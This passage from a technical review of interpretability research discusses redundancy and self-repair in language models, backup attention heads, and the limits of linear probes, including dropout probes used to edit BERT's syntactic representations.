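- Counterweight: A adds 8, and B subtracts half of whatever A adds.

| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | 7 (99.9%) | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) | −1 (27%) |
| Backup | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) | −1 (27%) |
| Counterweight | 3 (95%) | −1 (27%) | 7 (99.9%) | −1 (27%) |

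Removing one parallel head lowers the probability of the right name by less than 5 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 73, because the probability was saturated. Each head adds 4 logits whether or not the other is present. With a backup, removing either head alone has no effect even in logits, so a researcher who tests heads singly will discard both as irrelevant. With a counterweight, removing A lowers the total by only 4 logits, although A was adding 8. B has no information of its own about the right name, even though the model appears to have repaired half the damage.

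Real groups of components can be partly redundant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six neurons that help a model use "an" before a vowel. It tested all 64 combinations of the six with most other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers switched off. The neurons contributed unequally but could partly replace one another, and a few of the others could make up for the loss of the strongest. The paper calls this "redundant voting".

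### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the other in 99.3% of cases, and by 3.56 logits on average. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, including "name movers", which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name to the output.

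When Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", began to copy the name instead. They also found redundancy in the intact model, where two kinds of head signal that "John" has occurred twice. The model still did well when they ablated any one feed-forward block except the first, but it could not do the task when they ablated all the later blocks together.

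Researchers have since used joint ablation to look for backups deliberately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit, then measures which previously weak components have become important. A list of important components in the intact model would leave these out.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the leading token's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, including the responses of all later layers. For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it can also disrupt later layers.

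In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks normally lowered the leading token's logit, but they lowered it less once the heads that promoted the token were gone. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logits in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes, but nearly all of it came from feed-forward blocks lowering the logit less, and hardly any from other heads contributing more.

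Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

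Part of this repair involves no second copy of anything. Before producing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

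where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, and S/S′ is 1.02. The output then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 logits instead of −0.5, without any response from another head or neuron. Averaged across many layers, this mechanism made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication only.

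They traced another part to small sets of feed-forward neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. In Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive for more than 16% of tokens.

### Opposition in the intact model

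Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair generally comes from components that were already opposing the signal the researcher ablated. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether they are right, because it gives only two data points. A component that switches on after damage could produce the same two points as one that responds in proportion to the signal.

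They therefore varied the signal gradually. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between its values for a statement and its partner, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. They then measured the contribution of a later component by giving it the activation it would have for the partner statement, under the same kind of change to the core, and recording how much support the correct verdict lost.

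Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half-steps reasonably well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test on the name task showed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

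The straight line is good evidence against a switch that operates only after damage, but it does not show that every counterweight lacks information of its own. A component with own = 0 and γ = −2 opposes the verdict by 2 in the intact model and supports it by 2 at λ = −1. It can do this without a copy of the right answer, because at λ = −1 the core signals the wrong answer and the component still opposes the core. A component with own = 2 and γ = −2 is also a counterweight, but it contributes nothing in the intact model and adds 2 at λ = 0. The core is the same for both statements at λ = 0, so the information behind that support must reach the component by another route. This component behaves like a backup that responds gradually. The intercept is therefore more informative about redundancy than the sign of the slope.

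Ahmad and colleagues also report a sign of redundancy between core neurons. In models with two core neurons, making a small change to both affected the later components more than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. They attribute the difference to the signal that the other core neuron still carries when only one is changed. Their main results come from a single task and from components selected because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

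Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much different parts of the model contributed to repair on the name task. After they ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits. Only about a third of this (0.32) came from heads known to suppress the predicted name, which now suppressed it less. A net increase from all the other heads and feed-forward blocks accounted for 0.51, and the final normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 can't all be counted as backup activity, because it could include other components that had been opposing the right name and now opposed it less.

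They also found much less repair in larger models when they estimated the effect of removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution in each of six Pythia models. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12, because its suppression heads were weaker, leaving less suppression to release, and its other heads also responded less. This trend can't be extended to all behaviour, since the Chinchilla model of 7 billion parameters restored much more on factual prompts when it lost whole attention layers. But strong repair in GPT-2 small is still poor evidence that a large model will show strong repair too.

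### Parallel residual streams

Some recent transformers have several residual streams, which gives the network an obvious place to store duplicates. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four streams that exchange information at every layer. They set two streams to zero at one layer and then restored one of them. They measured damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when the damaged model predicts the same probabilities as the intact one and grows as the predictions move apart. Recovery is the fraction of that damage which disappears when one stream returns:

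recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream missing / KL with both missing)

After streams 0 and 2 were removed, restoring stream 0 reversed 81% of the damage on average across layers, and restoring stream 2 reversed 75%. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the two are redundant. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 reversed 82% but restoring stream 1 reversed only 67%, even though their activations were relatively similar. Similar activations were therefore not equally useful to the rest of the network, so a probe may read the less useful copy.

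The recovery figures overstate redundancy if read as the share of information the streams have in common. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams each move the logits by one unit in the same direction, and neither can replace the other. Removing both causes damage of 2² = 4 and removing one causes damage of 1² = 1, so restoring one stream recovers 75%. The ablations here were large, so the square is only an approximation, but recovery of about 75% is compatible with streams whose effects add up. The difference between streams 1 and 3 is more informative, because equal and interchangeable streams would not produce it.

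### Why redundancy arises

Width is the best-supported cause of redundancy within a layer. Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower final layers and found that redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer shrank. When the layer had only eight neurons, a probe needed about 90% of them to come close to full accuracy. Redundancy was also greater in networks trained on a larger set of images and in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes.

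Nanda and colleagues found that varying the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 had almost no effect on redundancy, even though dropout sets random neurons to zero during training and so penalises a network for relying on any single neuron. A penalty that discouraged neurons from varying together made no difference either. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the reason for GPT-2's backup heads, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in models that use it.

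It is harder to explain why training would produce repair after damage, because a model in normal use never loses an attention head. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can tolerate its failure. They have no direct evidence for this.

Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, which they call iterative inference. In their account, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer corrects some of its remaining errors. If an early head fails to copy a name, the name is still missing, so a later head with the same ability copies it. As evidence, they found that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in other kinds of text. These heads also copied names on the original task when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads contributed less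 when Rushing and Nanda added the head's own output to its input, as if that output signalled that the task was done. However, heads with more basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

Repair through weaker suppression needs a separate explanation. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that support for the right name rose above its final level in the middle layers and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked only at the output. They propose that smaller models learn suppression to correct this overshoot, and that some repair is a by-product of the correction. In the models they followed through training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, but they manipulated neither, so the cause remains unproven.

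## What does a probe's accuracy say about use?

A network can ignore one copy of a property and use another, but it can also compute something and never use it at all. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units with the weights

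W₁ = (1, 1, 0), W₂ = (1, 1, 1), W₃ = (0, 0, 1)

so the hidden activation is (i + j, i + j + k, k). The output weights are (0, 1, 0), which gives

output = 0 × (i + j) + 1 × (i + j + k) + 0 × k

For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden activation is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. The first unit's value is exactly i + j, so a probe on it predicts this subtotal perfectly without training. If we replace that value with 9, which the unit would have for the input (4, 5, 6), the output is still 6, because the first unit has an output weight of zero. A network that added this subtotal to k would output 9 + 3 = 12. The output does depend on i and j, but the second unit adds all three digits in one step, so the network doesn't use the subtotal to calculate the output.

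A researcher can get the same results from an unused copy of a feature that the network does use. We can change the output weights to (1, 0, 1), so that the network adds i + j to k and gives the same answer as before on every input. We then add a fourth unit that also computes i + j but has an output weight of zero. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the fourth unit, and changing that unit from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6. Concluding that the network doesn't use the subtotal would be correct for the original network, but here it is a false negative, because changing the first unit from 3 to 9 would raise the output to 12.

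The probe is perfect in both networks, so its accuracy can't distinguish the two cases.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses random labels to check whether a probe is memorising. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The activations can't encode these arbitrary labels, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

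Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

They call the gap "selectivity", a word that researchers also use for how little an edit disturbs other properties. The largest probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real labels but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high score may therefore depend heavily on memorising each word's usual part of speech. Considering the gap can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its gap was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points.

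The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task with random labels is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no learned parameters is the best possible solution to a control task. The real task requires context, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan found that a non-linear probe learned the random labels with 69.6% accuracy from GPT-2's activations, but only 45.7% from a GPT-2 with random weights. If the control task measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, the two figures should have been about equal. So the gap also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations.

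A large gap makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's success, but it is not evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. The probe on the first unit of the addition network has no parameters with which to memorise anything, yet the network does not use that unit.

A stricter test of decodability also can't show whether the model uses what a probe reads. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, defines "weak decodability" to mean that a probe predicts a property on new inputs similar to the training inputs. "Strong decodability" means that the same probe still works after researchers change the parts of the input that determine the property. The second test can expose a probe that relies on a coincidental cue. But an exact copy of a feature changes whenever the property does, so a probe that reads an unused copy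 will pass.

### Properties the training task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data that made a property useless for the task, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, and one training set contained about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose between answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

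A probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in a recurrent network trained only on past-tense sentences, and with 82.9% accuracy in one given ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences whose subjects were all singular, and with sentences whose objects were all singular. Across the three properties and four types of network, probe accuracy never differed by more than 2.6 percentage points between the two kinds of training. Memorised words can't explain the results, because the words that signalled the property in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set.

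Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the recurrent network started from random vectors and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But probes still beat guessing, and their accuracy still depended little on whether tense had varied in training.

In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. This result and the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed suggest that networks often carry information forward simply because it was in the input.

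These experiments don't prove that the networks' outputs were insensitive to tense. Training a network only on past-tense sentences neither encourages nor discourages the use of tense, and Ravichander and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether the outputs depended on it. The experiments do show that a high probe score is no evidence that the training task required the property.

### Accuracy and grammatical behaviour in 32 models

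*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models handle grammar better when probes can recover more grammatical structure from their activations. The study covered 32 transformers with publicly available weights, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and T5, ranging from 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

They trained three kinds of probe to recover parse trees from activations, using about 40,000 parsed sentences. The structural probe learns a matrix B for which

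‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two words and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between the words in the tree. The researchers then join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and the score is the share of correct links. The orthogonal structural probe does the same but restricts the matrix to a rotation followed by stretching. The head word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of the link right.

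To measure behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" with the same sentence containing "aggravates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Across the 32 models, they then fitted the line

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
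|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

On the first line, a model with a probe score 10 points higher scores only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The adjusted R² means the probe score accounts for about 5% of the differences between models. None of the three slopes is statistically significant.

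BLiMP divides its sets into 13 grammatical phenomena. The relationship was significant for only one, anaphor agreement (such as the choice between "himself" and "herself"), and only for the two structural probes. Even this may be a coincidence, because Agarwal and colleagues found a similar relationship with a control probe. They trained it to predict how similar two words are regardless of context, which requires no knowledge of sentence structure, yet its score predicted performance on irregular word forms about as well as the structural probe predicted anaphor agreement. For subject–verb agreement, where parse trees should matter most, all three slopes were slightly negative, though not significantly.

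They also looked at the particular link a model would need, which in the example above is the one between "prints" and "aggravate". They compared whether the probe found this link with whether the model passed the pair. In three of four difficult sets, the two results matched in 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Unrelated results would match in 50% of cases if either one were right half the time.

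The results are strong evidence against using these probes to predict grammatical performance, but weaker evidence about whether the models use the information the probes read. The slope for the structural probe is imprecise because it is based on only 32 models, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. Every model might also rely on parse information but differ on BLiMP for other reasons, or use a copy of that information that these probes don't read. Agarwal and colleagues ran no editing experiments, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

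### Accuracy and the damage from pruning

Li and colleagues had earlier compared probe accuracy with the effect of removing parts of a model. They trained a short series of vectors that, when placed before a text, made GPT-2 small output the name of the property being probed, without a separate classifier. For each of five properties, they removed the 96 of the model's 144 attention heads that were most useful for this task and measured how much its prediction error (loss) rose on ordinary text.

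| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest answer | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3% | 12.6% | 3.79 |
| Type of named entity | 93.8% | 15.9% | 4.22 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5% | 78.3% | 3.97 |
| Type of phrase | 86.7% | 35.7% | 3.75 |
| Semantic role | 85.5% | 33.4% | 3.62 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't reflect a property's importance, as earlier work with amnesic probing, an erasure-based method, had also found. Their own figures are less clear. The rankings of properties by accuracy and by importance have a correlation of 0.7, because the bottom two properties are the same in both. If we first subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, the correlation falls to 0.1. Five properties are too few to show whether accuracy tracks importance. Removing 96 random heads also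 raised the loss by 3.52, so the choice of property accounts for only a small part of the damage. Accuracy may be no better a guide for individual examples. In medical question answering, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering.

### Is decodability necessary for use?

Any property that a model uses must be decodable by some method, but a linear probe may miss it. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) calls decodability necessary for a causal role but measures it with linear probes.

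Suppose two neurons, p and q, are each +1 or −1, and the subject is plural when their signs match. The four combinations are equally common. The rest of the model computes

x = |p + q| − 1

which takes only two ordinary neurons, one for the positive values of p + q and one for the negative values. For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), x is 1, and for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), x is −1. If the model gives "are" a probability of σ(4x), it is 98% for plural subjects and 2% for singular ones. Reversing p alone changes the verb, so the model uses this encoding. But the average activation is (0, 0) for both plural and singular subjects. The mean-difference direction is therefore zero, and a linear probe trained with the logistic loss ends with zero weights and an accuracy of 50%. A probe with a small hidden layer could read the property perfectly.

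Even a non-linear probe can miss a property if it reads one token and the information is spread over several. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image transformers trained to count objects. Patching object tokens in the middle layers strongly affected the model's count, although linear probes could decode the count only weakly there. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens had no effect on the output. One possible explanation for the middle layers is that each token records only whether it contains an object, and later layers add up these records. Changing one token would then change the count, even though no single token holds the total.

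A direction can also strongly affect a model's output without encoding the property a researcher has in mind. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction with a far greater effect on the output than 100 random directions of the same size. It distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions and 100% for a probe on the full activation. The direction may affect the output by carrying some other information, so this result doesn't show that the model uses the problem type without encoding it.

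In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with decoding in six language models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf steered each model along the difference between its mean activations on prompts with and without worked examples. For decoding, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier activation to see which words it favours. Each method counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Steering succeeded but the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, while the reverse happened in only three.

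In five of the ten cases, a non-linear probe could find the answer, so the lens had missed it. The other five also fail to show that the model uses information no probe can decode. Nadaf looked for the answer in activations from unsteered prompts, but he argues that the steering vector supplies an instruction, such as "give the opposite", and not the answer. Steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, which left many later layers to compute the answer. An added vector can also supply information that the original activation lacked, so successful steering doesn't show that the unsteered model was using that information. By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that mean-difference steering fails for concepts that only a non-linear probe can read.

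In the table below, "decodable" means decodable by a linear probe. If a probe is accurate but an edit based on it has no effect, either cell of the top row could apply. If a probe performs at chance, either cell of the bottom row could apply.

| | The model uses the property | The model does not use the property |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The probe is accurate. The edit changes the output if it reaches the copy the model uses, and otherwise may have no effect. | The probe is accurate. The edit has no effect, unless it also changes something else that the model uses. |
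| Not decodable | The probe is near chance. Its direction doesn't track the property, so the edit is likely to miss the encoding the model uses. | The probe is near chance. The edit has no effect, unless it happens to disturb something else. |

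## Can a probe be trained to read every copy?

If a probe reads every copy of a property, edits guided by it should also reach the copy the model uses. Tucker and colleagues tried to train such a probe with dropout, which hides a random part of the activation from the probe during training. In two of their four BERT-based models, edits guided by these probes changed the output more than edits guided by ordinary ones. But dropout doesn't guarantee that the probe gives the used copy enough weight, and it also makes the probe read information that is only correlated with the property.

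### Training and editing with a dropout probe

The gradient-descent edit is older than the dropout probe. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, introduced it to test whether BERT uses grammatical structure. The version with dropout works as follows:

1. For each training batch, set a random share α of the probe's inputs to zero.
2. Adjust the probe's weights to predict the property from the remaining inputs, then draw a new mask for the next batch.
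3. After training, switch the masking off.
4. Edit a real activation by gradient descent, as with an ordinary probe, until the probe's error for the target parse falls below a chosen threshold.
5. Pass the edited activation through the rest of the model and compare the output with the original.

A probe that relies on a single copy makes large errors whenever the mask hides that copy, so a probe that also reads the others does better during training.

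### How masking changes the weights

For a linear probe with squared loss, we can calculate the effect exactly. Dropout normally divides the surviving inputs by 1 − α to keep the average score the same. It therefore multiplies each input zᵢ by a random number that is 0 with probability α and 1/(1 − α) otherwise. This number has a mean of 1 and a variance of α/(1 − α). The squared error, averaged over all masks, is the ordinary error plus the variance that the masks add to the score:

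average error = (w·z − a)² + α/(1 − α) × Σ wᵢ²zᵢ²

Averaged over the training data, the second term becomes a penalty on the weights:

α/(1 − α) × Σ wᵢ²E[zᵢ²]

where E[zᵢ²] is the average square of input i. With two exact copies, both averages are 1, so any dropout rate above zero makes the even split the best solution.

The result is less favourable in the noisy example, where the model reads z₁ and the cleaner copy is z₂. The average squares are 2 and 1.01, and α = 0.4 gives a factor of 2/3, so the best weights satisfy

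(2 + 1.333)w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + (1.01 + 0.673)w₂ = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2.333w₁ = 0.683w₂, so w₂ is about 3.4 times w₁ instead of 100 times. To reverse the score at z = (1, 1), take w = (1, 3.41):

2(w·z)/‖w‖² = 2 × 4.41/12.66 ≈ 0.697

z′ ≈ (1 − 0.697, 1 − 0.697 × 3.41) ≈ (0.30, −1.38)

The used copy moves from 1 to 0.30 but keeps its sign, and the model still prefers "are". For any α, the ratio w₂/w₁ is (1 + α)/(0.01 + α), which gives these results:

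| Share masked | w₁ : w₂ | Activation after the edit | Model's probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 100 | (0.98, −1.02) | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1 : 10 | (0.78, −1.18) | 96% |
| 0.4 | 1 : 3.4 | (0.30, −1.38) | 77% |
| 0.7 | 1 : 2.4 | (−0.01, −1.41) | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1 : 2.1 | (−0.15, −1.41) | 35% |

The edit changes the sign of z₁ only if the mask hides more than 69% of the inputs. Even at masking rates close to 100%, the probability of "are" falls no lower than 30%. Dropout also makes this probe less accurate. At α = 0.4, its squared error on unmasked inputs rises from 0.01 to 0.14, because the penalty shrinks the weights and puts a larger share of the total weight on the noisy copy.

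A researcher could push the edit further until z₁ reaches −1, but with α = 0.4 this moves z₂ to −5.8. The noise in z₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this value is 48 standard deviations from the average for singular subjects. The rest of the model has never received such an activation, and its output may change for reasons unrelated to grammatical number.

These calculations don't apply exactly to Tucker and colleagues' probes, which were three-layer non-linear networks, but they show that a dropout probe can increase an edit's effect without fully changing the copy the model uses.

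### Ambiguous sentences in the original BERT

Tucker and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer, with five random seeds and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. A depth probe predicted each word's depth in the parse tree, and a distance probe predicted the number of links between each pair of words.

They tested the edits on sentences with two possible parses. One suite had 243 sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall", in which BERT had to fill in the missing verb. The verb should be "were" if the man saw that both were tall, and "was" if the sentence joins two statements, that the man saw the girl and that the dog was tall. A second suite of 150 sentences included "When the dog scratched the vet … ran". Filling this gap with an adverb such as "quickly" means that the vet ran, while "she" means that the dog scratched the vet.

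For each sentence, the researchers edited the activations towards one parse and, separately, towards the other. If BERT uses the encoding, the two edits should push its predictions in opposite directions. Edits made with ordinary distance probes had this effect, as they had in the 2021 experiments on a larger BERT. Edits made with ordinary depth probes had little or no effect, but depth probes with a dropout rate of 0.4 produced a much larger one. The effect, averaged across layers, generally grew with the dropout rate and the number of gradient steps.

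A dropout probe may simply require a larger edit. Tucker and colleagues stopped each edit when the probe's error reached a set threshold, so edits with the same final error could move the activations by different distances. In the noisy example, reversing the score moves the activation by 2.0 with the ordinary probe and 2.5 with the dropout probe. But general damage from a larger edit would not explain why edits towards different parses favoured different words.

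### The question-answering model

In 2021, Tucker and colleagues found that their edits had no consistent effect on the answers of a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering. The probes read grammatical structure accurately and the edits produced the intended parse trees, but the answers depended more on which layer was edited than on which parse was chosen. The researchers suggested that the model might not use syntax, but accepted that their result couldn't prove this.

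The dropout study tested another question-answering BERT with three suites of about 190 to 260 prompts each. One prompt was "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The answer should start with "the men" if the sentence means that both groups were tall, and with "the women" otherwise. The other two suites used a relative clause or a phrase such as "with the telescope" that could modify different parts of the sentence.

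Ordinary depth probes again gave noisy results, and ordinary distance probes had a small effect. Dropout probes had larger and steadier effects in the expected directions. In one comparison of distance probes at layer 2, switching between parses changed the model's probabilities by at most 2% with ordinary probes and by roughly 20% with probes that used a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were smaller in the relative-clause and telescope suites.

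This is good evidence that the earlier null result was a false negative, although dropout was not the only change. Tucker and colleagues trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30, and found that the effect of ordinary distance probes shrank when training stopped at 30. However, they also compared dropout rates on the same model with the same training limit, which isolates the effect of dropout.

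Dropout made the edits more effective even though it made the probes worse at identifying the root of a sentence and at predicting distances between words, so greater accuracy can't explain the improvement. A researcher who chose the most accurate probe would have chosen one without dropout. These results agree with the noisy example, but the experiments don't establish that a redundant copy was the cause. Dropout could also have made the probes respond more smoothly to small changes, which would give gradient descent a more useful direction to follow.

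### Inserting the correct parse

If the question-answering model uses grammatical structure, supplying the correct structure should help it answer difficult questions. Tucker and colleagues wrote 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" The verb "were" shows that the answer is the keys. They edited the model's activations at layer 4 towards the correct parse, which they generated from the sentence template.

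The edits raised the model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one, and probes with more dropout usually raised it further. But very strong edits using the probes with the most dropout made performance worse. Tucker and colleagues suspected that these edits produced activations unlike any the model normally receives.

The validation results the researchers used to choose the layer show a similar pattern. At layer 4, the best F1 score was 73.4 without dropout and 75.8 with a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. When the researchers continued the edit until the probe's error fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the score fell from 75.8 to 67.2 with a dropout rate of 0.3, but only from 73.4 to 71.9 without dropout. These differences are uncertain because the validation set was small. The share of exactly correct answers changes in steps of about 1.6 points, which suggests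 the set contained only 64 prompts.

### The inference models

Tucker and colleagues found no effect in two versions of BERT trained on natural language inference, one with ordinary training and one also trained on HANS, a dataset designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. A typical test prompt paired "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" with "The keys are green". Both models always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. No edit guided by a distance probe changed their probabilities by more than 1% at any dropout rate.

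The researchers concluded that these models may not use syntax, but their experiment leaves other explanations open. If the models were almost certain of their answers, a substantial change in the logits could have barely changed the probabilities. The edit also changed only the tokens of the ambiguous sentence. Attention heads in earlier layers could already have copied information about that sentence to the tokens of the second one, and a dropout probe can't correct a copy at a token that the researchers don't edit.

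The researchers also tried inserting the correct parse on 486 HANS prompts, such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced". The ordinary model answered 50% of them correctly, and the edit didn't help. The HANS-trained model already answered 99% correctly, so a correct parse could hardly improve its score. A better test would have inserted the wrong parse to see whether accuracy fell.

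### Image classifiers and trained agents

Tucker and colleagues ran similar experiments on networks that do not process language. In the first, they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used probes to tell the network whether each image showed an animal or a vehicle. This raised its accuracy from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary linear probe and to 54% with a dropout probe. Two-layer probes produced much larger gains than linear ones.

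Dropout did not help in the simulated road junction. When the researchers hid nearby cars from one driving agent, it avoided collisions in only 86% of trials. After they edited its activations to indicate the cars' true positions, the median success rate rose above 99% with an ordinary probe and with every dropout rate up to 0.8, but reached only 94% at 0.9. The ordinary probe worked even though the two halves of the network's activations shared information about nearby cars, so redundancy by this measure does not mean that an ordinary probe will miss what the network uses.

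In a third experiment, a parent agent had to search a five-by-five grid for a child agent, which could not move but could send messages. When the researchers gave the child a false location, the parent never found it. Correcting the child's activations raised the success rate to nearly 80%. When the researchers edited only the first one or two time steps, the edits were less effective with low dropout rates than with no dropout, but more effective with rates above 0.5. The researchers had no explanation for this.

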